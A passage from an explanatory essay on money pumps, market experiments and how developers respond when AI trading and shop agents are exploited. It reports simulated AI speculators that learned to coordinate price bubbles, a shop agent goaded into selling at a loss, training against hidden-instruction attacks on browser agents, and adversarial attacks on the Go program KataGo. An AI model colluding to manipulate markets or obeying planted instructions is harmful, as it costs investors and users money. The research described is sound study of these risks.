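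The people who lost these sums may each have been consistent. Suppose one trader sells a ticket on the first candidate for 30 cents, another sells the second for 32 and a third sells the third for 35. Each trader's beliefs may be coherent, but an arbitrageur can buy all three tickets for 97 cents. The inconsistency is between the traders, so making each of them more consistent would not remove it.

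An AI agent that posted inconsistent prices would face the same searchers. If Gemini 2.5 Pro traded on its conflicting forecasts about a blockade of Taiwan, automated traders would probably notice within seconds. Whether they traded against it would depend on how much the agent would buy and how long they had to wait for payment.

### Speculators that learn to create bubbles

Future trading agents may learn to work together to manipulate other investors. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a Luohan Academy abstract of research from the Wharton School, describes a model with investors who buy when prices rise, arbitrageurs with limited means, and a few well-informed speculators. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) links the finance professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou to the work.

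Suppose a share is worth $100. The speculators buy heavily at an average of $102 and push the price to $104. Investors who follow trends see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $110. The speculators sell to them at an average of $107, making $5 a share, and the price falls back to $100. A single speculator might lack the money to start the rise, so the scheme works better if several buy at the same time.

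In the simulations, the AI speculators could plan ahead and were trained by reinforcement learning. They learned to coordinate without communicating by making their trades depend on past prices. When enough money followed trends, they settled on creating bubbles and profiting from them, and also on driving prices down and profiting from the fall.

These losses are simulated, and they don't require any inconsistency in the victims. A trend follower can respond to every price rise in the same way and still lose, because it mistakes rises caused by speculators' trades for signs that the share is worth more. Timber Hill's program also reacted differently to the same purchase depending on how the buyer split it. Fixing that inconsistency would not protect a trend follower from a bubble. It would have to learn when a price rise doesn't reflect new information, and perhaps give up a strategy that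 works in calmer markets.

### Why nobody can give a general rate

None of these cases shows how often agents lose money through inconsistency. To calculate a rate, someone would need to count how many deals agents make and in how many an opponent exploited them. Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but those contracts are private, and none of the three appears to publish its agents' losses. Companies generally have no duty to report that an agent accepted a poor price.

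The owner may not know about the losses either. Participants in Project Deal who had the weaker agent didn't notice that they were getting worse prices, and a company that sees only its own agent's deals would have similar trouble noticing. A supplier also has good reason to keep quiet about a phrase that reliably wins it better terms.

Even a complete record of a negotiation can't show whether an agent overpaid because it was inconsistent or because it bargained badly. Suppose an agent agrees to pay $98,000 after the supplier describes the price as a favour to a loyal customer. To tell the two explanations apart, the company would need to know whether the agent would have paid the same amount if the supplier had simply stated the price, and the log doesn't record that. The company could find out by rerunning the negotiation many times without the mention of a favour, provided it had kept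 the full conversation and still had access to the same version of the model.

The cases that became public are an unusual selection. Anthropic and the Journal invited people to attack the shop and then wrote about it, and the Norwegian trades set off an exchange's alarms and ended in court. Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger, so it is one of the few places where researchers can look for every case. Even there, the two estimates for the same year differ more than a hundredfold, depending on which trades count as arbitrage.

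## Does losing money in markets make people more consistent?

Records of AI agents' losses rarely show whether inconsistency caused them, let alone whether the losses made later agents more consistent. Experiments on people give better evidence on both questions, because economists have run money pumps on volunteers and recorded what changed. The comparison is limited, since people can learn from a loss by themselves, whereas most AI agents change only when a developer changes them.

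Most of these experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal. Suppose a safe bet gives an 80% chance of $5, and a risky bet gives a 20% chance of $20. A person picks the safe bet when asked to choose between them, but says the risky one is worth $6 and the safe one $4 when asked to price them. An experimenter can sell the person the risky bet for $6, swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4, which leaves the person with no bet and a $2 loss.

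The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, first reported the pattern. When people played for real, 32% of the answers combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the risky one, and only 5% showed the opposite combination. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the prize and subtracting too little for the chance of not winning it. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work and confirmed it instead.

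The reversals seldom come from cyclic preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later had people choose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between their prices for the two bets. In about two thirds of the reversals that could be classified this way, people took the money over the risky bet even though they had priced the bet higher. Only 10% involved a cycle among the choices. The money pump works mainly because people rank the bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them.

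### Pumping people on purpose

In a 1985 experiment that Braga describes, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien had people choose between the bets in each of six pairs and price the bets, then repeat both tasks. After the first run, the experimenter put each participant through one losing cycle of trades for every pair on which they had reversed. Participants knew that he could make any trade that fitted their answers, but not that he planned to profit from it. Their average number of reversals fell from 2.42 to 1.60, compared with a fall from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group without the losing trades.

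The pumped group improved more, but it started out worse and the two groups finished almost level, so some of its improvement may have come from an unusually bad first run. Its remaining reversals were also smaller. The average difference between the two prices fell from $3.27 to $1.77, which left less for an experimenter to take. In the group without the losing trades, the difference fell from $4.79 to $3.41.

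In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put much more pressure on people to be consistent. They showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and took money from anyone who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They repeated the same pair until the person's prices agreed with the choice. On the first pair, 29 people reversed in this way, and they stopped after losing money 1.7 times on average. Braga reports that 16 people reversed on the second pair and seven on the third.

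The third pair gives the best evidence that the losses caused the change. By then, 40 people had lost money at least once, and only one of them reversed. Of the 43 who had never lost money, six reversed. The 40 had all shown they were prone to reversing, so without the losses they would probably have reversed more often than the others.

It's less clear what they learned. As Braga points out, nobody in this experiment played any of the bets, so the bets' value didn't matter to participants. To avoid being exploited, they only had to avoid pricing the bet they had rejected above the one they had chosen. Someone could learn to do that without getting better at judging what either bet was worth, much as a model trained against an arbitrageur might learn only to pass the arbitrageur's checks.

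Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether exploiting people's inconsistency on some bets makes them more consistent on others. They pumped people on bets for money and also asked them to choose between and price hypothetical bets on experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could take anything from them. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, reversals declined on the hypothetical bets too, mainly because people lowered their prices for the risky bets rather than changing which bet they chose.

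A follow-up by Cherry and Shogren found that people who had been through the money pump also tended to put lower prices on other long shots, when there was no safe bet to compare them with. The change therefore extended beyond the original pair of bets, and it addressed the main source of the problem, which is that people tend to overprice risky bets. But offering less for long shots is still a rule of thumb about one kind of gamble. A person who followed it could still choose a different cancer treatment when a doctor describes the results in terms of deaths instead of survivors.

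Cherry and Shogren also found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had effects similar to those of real losses. If an explanation works as well as a loss, people can become more consistent in this respect without anyone exploiting them.

### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from such experiments. They argue that people outside the laboratory usually meet an open money pump only in a confidence trick, where a simple habit such as ignoring unsolicited offers probably protects them. That habit works just as well for people with very inconsistent preferences. In most markets, a person who overprices something sees only the selling price and whether he got it.

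They tested the effect of this weaker feedback on 175 students at the University of East Anglia, who traded in groups of five or seven. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18, worth £3.42 on average, and the other gave an 81% chance of £4, worth £3.24. Students named buying and selling prices for each bet in auctions that ran for six rounds. The middle price in the group became the market price, and after each round everyone learned that price and whether they had traded. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

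| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet, gave risky bet a higher selling price | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose risky bet, gave safe bet a higher selling price | 10 students | 19 students |
| Chose safe bet, gave risky bet a higher buying price | 39 students | 41 students |
| Chose risky bet, gave safe bet a higher buying price | 10 students | 12 students |

The total number of reversals rose slightly for both selling and buying prices. People also often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and this inconsistency did shrink. For the risky bet, the average gap fell from £1.46 to £0.53. Among the students whose prices set the market price, it fell from £1.65 to £0.20, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

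An auction penalizes only some mistakes. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a student, who offers £5 for it. If the market price is £4, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to offer less next time. If the price is £6, she doesn't get the bet and loses nothing. A seller who asks too much may similarly miss a good sale. Repetition can therefore teach people not to haggle in an auction where haggling doesn't work, which would narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. But each auction concerned only one bet, so a student couldn't learn from it that she had priced the risky bet above one she liked better.

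Loomes and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and their design may have made it harder for the students to learn from losses. They played out only one randomly chosen decision, at the end, so the students never experienced a loss between rounds.

Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people play the bets as they went along. Groups of five tried to sell each bet to the experimenter, who bought from whoever asked least and paid the second-lowest price. Over five repetitions, among people who chose the safe bet, the share who priced the risky one higher fell from 75% to 28%. Among those who chose the risky bet, the share who priced the safe one higher rose from 8% to 33%. The percentages in Braga's review imply that total reversals fell from about 29 to 18 out of 60.

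Braga questions whether this was a real improvement, since the final prices may not have reflected what people wanted any better than the first ones. Sellers moved their prices towards the last market price, which was always near the bottom of the range. Prices for the risky bet varied most, so they could fall the most. The usual reversal could therefore have faded because people were copying a low price. Sellers may also have learned from losing the risky bet, which four of the five had to play in each round.

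In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) tested both explanations in two experiments. They found little sign of copying but strong evidence that people cut their prices after a bad result. Moderate market experience removed the usual reversal, but with more experience people developed the opposite one, choosing the risky bet while pricing the safe bet higher.

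An experimenter can still pump money from those people by reversing the roles of the two bets. If someone prefers the risky bet but now prices it at $3 and the safe bet at $4, the experimenter can sell him the safe bet for $4, swap it for the risky one, and buy that back for $3. The losses led people to lower their price for the risky bet but didn't show them how far to lower it. An opponent who kept using the old sequence of trades would wrongly conclude that the weakness had gone.

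Real money may matter more than repeated losses. Braga describes an experiment by Peter Bohm in which finance students and bank employees compared 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months with 1,200 in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher. In a group of 32 students who bid for real payments and had not been exploited beforehand, the figure was only 15%, and the opposite reversal was about as common.

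### Children with sports cards

The best evidence that ordinary trading makes people generally more consistent comes from a study at a shopping mall in the southern United States. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, List and Millimet (2005) had children aged 6 to 18 make 11 choices between bundles of juice boxes and bags of chips. Suppose a child chooses three of each over five juices and one bag of chips, then later chooses five juices and one bag over four of each. Her choices conflict because together they imply that she prefers three of each to four of each.

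List and Millimet ran their experiment at a mall that was hosting a sports card show. They gave about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to 110 of 219 children who had never traded cards, choosing them by the hour they arrived. Seven months later, they repeated their consistency test with gum and candy bars. Among the children who returned, 23 of the 42 who had been given cards had become more consistent, compared with 12 of the 31 who had not.

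Two children never traded the cards they were given, and eight who got no gift traded anyway. Allowing for this, List and Millimet estimate that trading would raise a child's chance of becoming more consistent by between 6.4 and 36.9 percentage points. That range leaves out the uncertainty from having only 73 children. Including it widens the range to between −13 and 54 points, so the true effect could be zero, although List and Millimet call the evidence robust. Two thirds of the original children also didn't return.

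In *The Market*, an earlier paper by List and Millimet (2004), children who became regular traders had 3.6 fewer conflicts on average in the second test, while those who only traded away their gift had 0.4 fewer. Regular practice may explain the difference, but the children chose whether to keep trading, and those who did may have been learning faster anyway.

If the effect is real, it is much more general than what Chu and Chu taught their subjects. Card trading improved choices about snacks, though nobody ran a money pump on the children. Practice in weighing one thing against another could have caused the improvement without any exploitation.

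List and Millimet also set up markets in which every buyer was an inexperienced child with inconsistent choices. Prices still settled near the level where supply matched demand, but the sellers got more of the gains from trade. With experienced, consistent children, the two sides shared the gains more evenly. Since experience and consistency went together, the inexperienced buyers may simply have been worse at bargaining.

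### When competition removes the loss

Markets could also favour consistency even if nobody learns from their losses, because inconsistent traders could lose money until they no longer affect prices. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 2006 that if people can trade on every possible event and are equally patient, those with the most accurate beliefs end up with the wealth.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann believes this, while Ben thinks the chance is 50%, and on each toss both bet all their money, split between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. Every head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by 1.2, and every tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, her wealth relative to his has grown about 7.5-fold. Ben falls behind because his estimate is wrong, even though his probabilities add up to one and nobody could make a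 Dutch book against him.

Blume and Easley assume that all traders maximise expected utility, so their theorem is about accuracy and patience among traders who are already consistent. They also showed that the result can fail when some events have no market.

*Safety in Markets* (2007) poses a bigger problem for the idea that competition punishes inconsistency. Laibson and Yariv studied consumers whose preferences may change over time and who may be wrong about how they will behave later. They proved that in a competitive market, no such consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with, although a monopolist could exploit the same people.

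Suppose Sam will receive $3,000 this year, $2,000 next year and $1,000 the year after. He always gives the current year twice the weight of any later year, and an extra dollar matters less to him the more he has that year (the figures below assume logarithmic utility). Only one dealer will trade with him.

1. This year, the dealer offers $2,913 now and $1,456 in each later year. Sam is just willing to accept, because he likes having the later years evened out.
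2. Next year, the second year has become the present and counts double. Sam is now just willing to swap his two payments of $1,456 for $1,835 at once and $918 a year later.

Sam ends up with less in every year than he had at the start, and the dealer keeps $334. If dealers compete until they make no profit, and there is no interest, Sam's first trade gives him payments of $3,000, $1,500 and $1,500. A year later he trades the last two payments for $2,000 and $1,000, which gives him the same payments he started with. He has changed his mind just as much, but he has lost no money and so has no reason to become more consistent.

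The theorem covers preferences that change over time, but not choices that depend on wording, and it assumes that trading is free. An earlier version, *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), found that when trading has a cost, people can lose money this way, but plausibly only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. If each trade cost $10, Sam would lose $20 by making a trade and then undoing it, but he wouldn't make the first trade if he knew he would undo it.

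Competition could protect people from the preference-reversal pump too. Suppose several dealers each value both bets at $4, the average payoff of each. If one tried to sell the risky bet for $6, another would offer it for $5, and the price would fall towards $4. Someone who bought the risky bet for $4, swapped it for the safe bet and sold that for $4 would lose nothing.

This protection depends on the agent comparing offers. The AI shoppers in Magentic Marketplace that took the first proposal would gain little if a second seller offered a better one. It also depends on the dealers setting the prices. If an agent announces that it will pay $6 for the risky bet, the first dealer to respond can sell at $6, and having more dealers only makes it more likely that one will notice. Adding counterparties therefore weakens the pressure on an agent that compares offers but strengthens it on one that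 posts its own prices, as Timber Hill's program did.

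## How do developers respond when their agents are exploited?

Using a language model doesn't change it, so after a loss, the company that developed the model or the business that rents it to run a shop usually has to fix the problem. The fixes range from adding a sentence to the model's instructions to training it on general principles.

### New instructions

The narrowest response is to add an instruction to the prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. After Anthropic employees goaded the AI agent running its office shop into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, the company's fixes included an instruction to check prices before quoting them. Such an instruction takes minutes to write and applies from the next conversation.

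The model still has to decide when the line applies. Suppose a shop owner adds, "Don't give discounts to people who say they work here." The rule doesn't mention a customer who claims to be a journalist, so the model must guess whether the owner would refuse him too. An employee might argue that today is an exception. The rule and the argument are both text in the same conversation, and a persuasive customer can keep adding more.

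Instructions about an agent's general attitude may change little. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to see that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved its results six times as much. Some of the cooperative agents did follow their orders, deliberately accepting books that their owners had ranked lower so that nobody would go home without one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026).

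### Limits outside the model

Software around the model can block a payment even if the model has agreed to it. In the coffee bean game, where the seller valued each bean at $4, a program that rejected any sale below $4 would have prevented every losing deal. The seller would not have needed to see through the ransom story or the climate warning. The owner could also check the program easily, since it only compares two numbers.

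A price floor doesn't prevent bad deals above it, though. Suppose a seller insists on $6 a bean when the buyer's request is worded neutrally, but accepts $4.10 after hearing a good story. A buyer with $30 then gets seven beans instead of five, and the seller's profit falls from $10 to 70 cents. The program approves the sale. The seller is as inconsistent as before, and the buyer has taken almost everything the seller stood to gain. The floor also has to be right. If the beans' value rises to $5 and nobody updates the program, it will approve sales at a loss.

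Another safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before it commits. Anthropic left this step out of Project Deal, in which agents traded employees' belongings, but noted that it doesn't think real agents should work without it. One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, which he would presumably have noticed if the agent had asked him. Having both owners approve each of the 186 deals would have taken 372 approvals, or about five per participant. That is manageable for a one-week market among colleagues, but not for a company whose agent makes thousands of purchases. People are also worse at spotting a poor price than a duplicate purchase, as the participants with the weaker agent showed.

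In September 2025, Google announced a more formal version of these limits, the Agent Payments Protocol, a shared set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Under the protocol, the user cryptographically signs digital documents called mandates, so anyone can check who signed them and whether they have been altered since. A user who is present for the purchase signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs one in advance that sets out what it may buy and on what conditions. The signed mandate gives the shop and the payment company evidence that she authorised the purchase.

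If a user's mandate authorises her agent to book a hotel room for up to $300, a seller can't charge her $350, and an attacker can't use a hidden command to buy a television under that mandate. But her agent might pay $220 for a room when the hotel describes it plainly and $290 when the hotel calls the same room a treat she deserves, and the mandate allows both payments. If the hotel can see the $300 limit, it also knows the most it can try to charge.

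Anthropic has considered something similar for negotiations. In October 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's summary of the article, one idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网's summary adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models. The open questions include how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid.

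Most of this concerns loyalty and fairness. Anthropic reportedly wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. The question about suspicion bears more directly on exploitation, because an agent has to be suspicious enough to catch forged board papers without being so suspicious that it misses good deals. But suspicion helps mainly against false statements, and an agent that doubted every claim a seller made could still favour whichever offer came first.

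Anthropic's researchers have also compared AI agents with human ones. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such an exam could easily present the same offer in several wordings to check whether the agent's choice changes. Developers would then have a reason to train for consistency even if no opponent had ever exploited their agents.

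### Rounds of attack and training

Some attacks change too quickly for fixed limits to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agents that operate a web browser, and any page such an agent opens may contain hidden instructions from a stranger. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, rewarding the model for finding text that made the agent do something its user hadn't asked for. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the successful attacks and ran the attacking model again. A month earlier, Anthropic had described training Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewarding it for not obeying them. Anthropic also used filters to scan what the agent read and human testers to look for attacks the filters missed. Neither company said it had solved the problem, and OpenAI compared it to scams, which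 people will probably never eliminate.

This cycle resembles the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, which adapts to one trader after another, but the cycle protects against planted commands rather than inconsistency. A developer could build a similar cycle for bargaining. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have already trained a seller against a fixed buyer. The developer would next train the buyer against that seller, then a new seller against the improved buyer, and so on.

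Bargaining is harder to score than resistance to hidden commands, because an agent either obeys a command or doesn't, while several prices may be acceptable for the same bicycle. A developer could avoid having to decide what the bicycle is worth by making each offer twice, once in neutral words and once in the attacker's, and penalising any difference between the agent's answers. But the agent could pass this test by accepting a terrible price both times, so the developer would also have to reward good prices.

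Profit alone doesn't show whether an agent has become more consistent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the technical report it published with the model, includes results from Vending-Bench 2. In this simulation by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, and some of its suppliers overcharge or try to trick it. The score is the money left at the end. A higher score could mean that the model has become more consistent, or that it haggles harder or stocks more popular drinks.

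### Training on broad principles

The most general response is to train a model on principles that cover situations nobody has listed. OpenAI sets out its principles in the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). An earlier version aimed to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request and included default guidance on formatting, as OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

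- Faithfulness to human intent: understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI treats this as the foundation.
- Minimising harm: keeping within firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency: being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- Human agency: strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
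- Care: attending to the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the first reason OpenAI gives for the change is that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This reason is unrelated to trade. The change may also be smaller than it seems. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI kept the absolute prohibitions and made no fundamental change to the order of authority among itself, developers and users.

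OpenAI's earlier list of risks covered misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. According to Mowshowitz, the list in the new Spec has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties. That entry covers an opponent who uses a strange story to talk a seller out of its beans. But OpenAI could address this risk by making models more wary of strangers, without making their choices any more consistent.

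A few provisions do cover consistency in particular cases. The Spec says the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent, and should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if someone describes the task as a simulation or a test. The second rule could help an AI shopkeeper whose customer says that the shop is only a game and that free snacks will hurt nobody. But Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. Losing the snacks is arguably a direct effect of giving them away, so a shopkeeper that read the rule literally might not apply it.

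Another new part of the Spec tells models to use context, including earlier conversations and memories, to work out what people want. An agent that does this well will often answer the same question differently in different contexts. If a user has mentioned that her laptop broke this morning, her agent should be willing to pay more for fast delivery, but it should not pay more because the seller remarks that people like her are always in a hurry. Training an agent to ignore all context would protect it from the seller, but the agent would then serve its user badly. It has to keep track of who supplied the context and whether that context is evidence of what the user wants.

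The Spec also limits how far an agent should go in making its user's preferences consistent. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Suppose a user says on Monday that she prefers the cheap hotel and on Tuesday that she prefers the one by the beach, though the prices haven't changed. An agent that settled on one ranking would be harder to exploit, but it would be making the choice for her. Under the Spec, it should point out the conflict and let her decide.

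OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The company is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

Anthropic made a similar choice earlier. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, and explained there that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to unforeseen situations. A rigid rule may also teach a model something unintended. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

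Anthropic also counts resistance to manipulation among the advantages of rules, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions partly because of such advantages. It therefore treats the danger of exploitation as an argument for firm rules in a few important cases, not as the reason for its general preference for judgement.

One exercise in the constitution comes closer to a uniform way of deciding. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and pick the response that would be the best policy for all of them. An AI shopkeeper that heard a sad story from a customer short of money would ask what discount it could afford to give everyone who might tell that story. This makes its answers consistent across customers who send the same message, but not across different wordings of the same request.

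Commentators disagree about how similar the two companies' approaches are. 凤凰网 likens OpenAI's revision to Anthropic's constitution, while Mowshowitz thinks the gap may have widened, because OpenAI still relies on rules of action and Anthropic emphasises character. Neither company presents its document as a way to give models a single decision procedure because opponents had exploited them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* comes closest to that, by proposing to train models with Dutch books.

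### Why patches usually come first

Most businesses that use AI agents can't do much to retrain them, but a shop that rents a model can still rewrite the prompt, add a price floor or switch to another model. The shop is also the first to lose money, so the first response to exploitation will usually be one of these patches, even if retraining would work better.

A patch is also easy to check. The owner can take the conversation in which a customer got a free tungsten cube, replay it 20 times with the new instruction, and count how often the customer still gets one. Retraining takes longer and can change behaviour unrelated to the loss. A developer that trains a model to resist emotional appeals from buyers also needs to check that the model still responds kindly to a customer whose medicine hasn't arrived.

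Suppose a discount trick costs a shop $200 a month and the owner can block it with an hour's work. If 10,000 shops use the same model, the trick costs them $2 million a month, which might well justify retraining. But the developer loses money only if the shops notice, blame the model and move to a competitor. The large developers release new models several times a year, though, and adding consistency exercises to a training run they have already planned would cost much less than a separate run.

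An owner who wants a broader fix can switch to a newer or larger model, as Anthropic did with its shop. But Zhang and colleagues' tests with hints suggested that the best trader may not be the most consistent.

Some weaknesses give no single owner a reason to act. In Project Deal, one Opus agent asked $75 for a folding bike, another offered $55, and the seller proposed splitting the difference at $65. Both owners might be content with that price. But if the seller always splits the difference, a buyer that knows this can offer $35 and get the bike for $55. Once every buyer does this, opening offers will stop meaning much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes when many agents interact. The developer is better placed than any one owner to notice such a problem, and a change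 to the model would reach every agent that uses it.

Patches may also become less attractive as they accumulate. Suppose a shop owner prompts an agent to match any competitor's price, then, after a loss, adds a line telling it never to sell below cost. If a customer shows the agent a competitor's real price that is below the shop's cost, the agent can't follow both instructions, and which one it follows may depend on which the customer mentions. The patch has created a new inconsistency for an opponent to exploit. The owner tested each line separately but never tested them together. Ten such lines form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 40 lines form 780.

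At some point the owner may find it easier to replace the whole list of patches with a single instruction, such as comparing every offer with what the goods are worth to the shop. The owner would be doing this because the patches had become unmanageable, even if no opponent had yet exploited a conflict between them. OpenAI faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, and its Model Spec includes an updated chain of command that determines which instruction applies when two conflict.

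Although five broad values make only ten pairs, Mowshowitz points out that they often conflict too. For instance, a buyer's agent that knows its user is desperate for a flat has to be honest with the landlord without revealing how badly the user wants it. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A model that has learned the values but not how to weigh them could still resolve the same conflict differently from one conversation to the next.

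## Do repairs protect against exploits that were not trained on?

Repairs to one leading Go program failed against newly trained opponents, while a poker program's repairs came with better guarantees. These examples come from games because businesses rarely publish how their repaired agents fare against new attacks. Games also suit this kind of test because they have a clear winner and anyone with enough computing power can train a new opponent against the repaired program.

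### Go: new attacks on a repaired program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning.

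The adversary first learned to win by ending the game early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the strict scoring rules of computer Go, KataGo then got no points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness.

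The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary is bad at ordinary Go, and human amateurs easily beat it.

KataGo chooses each move by examining possible continuations, and the number it examines is called "visits". The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

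Misjudging a ring of stones is closer to a false belief than to an inconsistency. But with either kind of weakness, the opponent can study the repaired agent before choosing the next attack.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

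Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Practice positions.** They took later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much practice on ring positions.
- **Repeated attack and repair.** They trained KataGo against the adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and went through this cycle nine times.
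- **A different network.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of neural network, a convolutional network, learned to judge a group's safety from local features and so failed on large rings. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network.

| Defence | Games won by the original adversary | Games won by newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
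| Practice positions | None | 91% at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| Repeated attack and repair | A few percent at most | One adversary: 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096. Another: 42% at 65,536 |
| A different network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence worked well against the original adversary but failed against a new one. The new adversaries also took fairly little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% of what had gone into training the version of KataGo it beat.

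Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, such as a bigger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. A human who understands the trick can defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured.

The 91% in the table came from a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gave the adversary two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack to the training positions, along with newer ring attacks. By May, a version trained on both was available, and when Tseng and colleagues tested it, another ring attack beat it in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits.

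The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of attack and repair, an adversary that started without seeing the intermediate versions won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The latest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and newer versions may resist better.

The same pattern appears outside Go. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle across machine learning in which each defence counters a specific attack and then fails against the next attack. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports eight rounds of attack and repair on simulated driving and humanoid robots. New attacks beat earlier defences, repairs recovered some of the losses, and a few failures persisted throughout. By the fifth round, the attacker had begun to target the defence itself.

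Finding weaknesses may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for game situations where an agent fails, without training an adversary.

### Poker: using an opponent's probes

Poker programs used to have a weakness that came from simplifying the game. In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips, so the two-player game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to work through. Programs therefore planned for a few bet sizes and treated any other bet as one of those. For example, a program might respond to a $150 bet as if it were $100. This is almost the reverse of inconsistency, because the program responds the same way to bets that need different responses, but an opponent can still exploit it by choosing the bet size.

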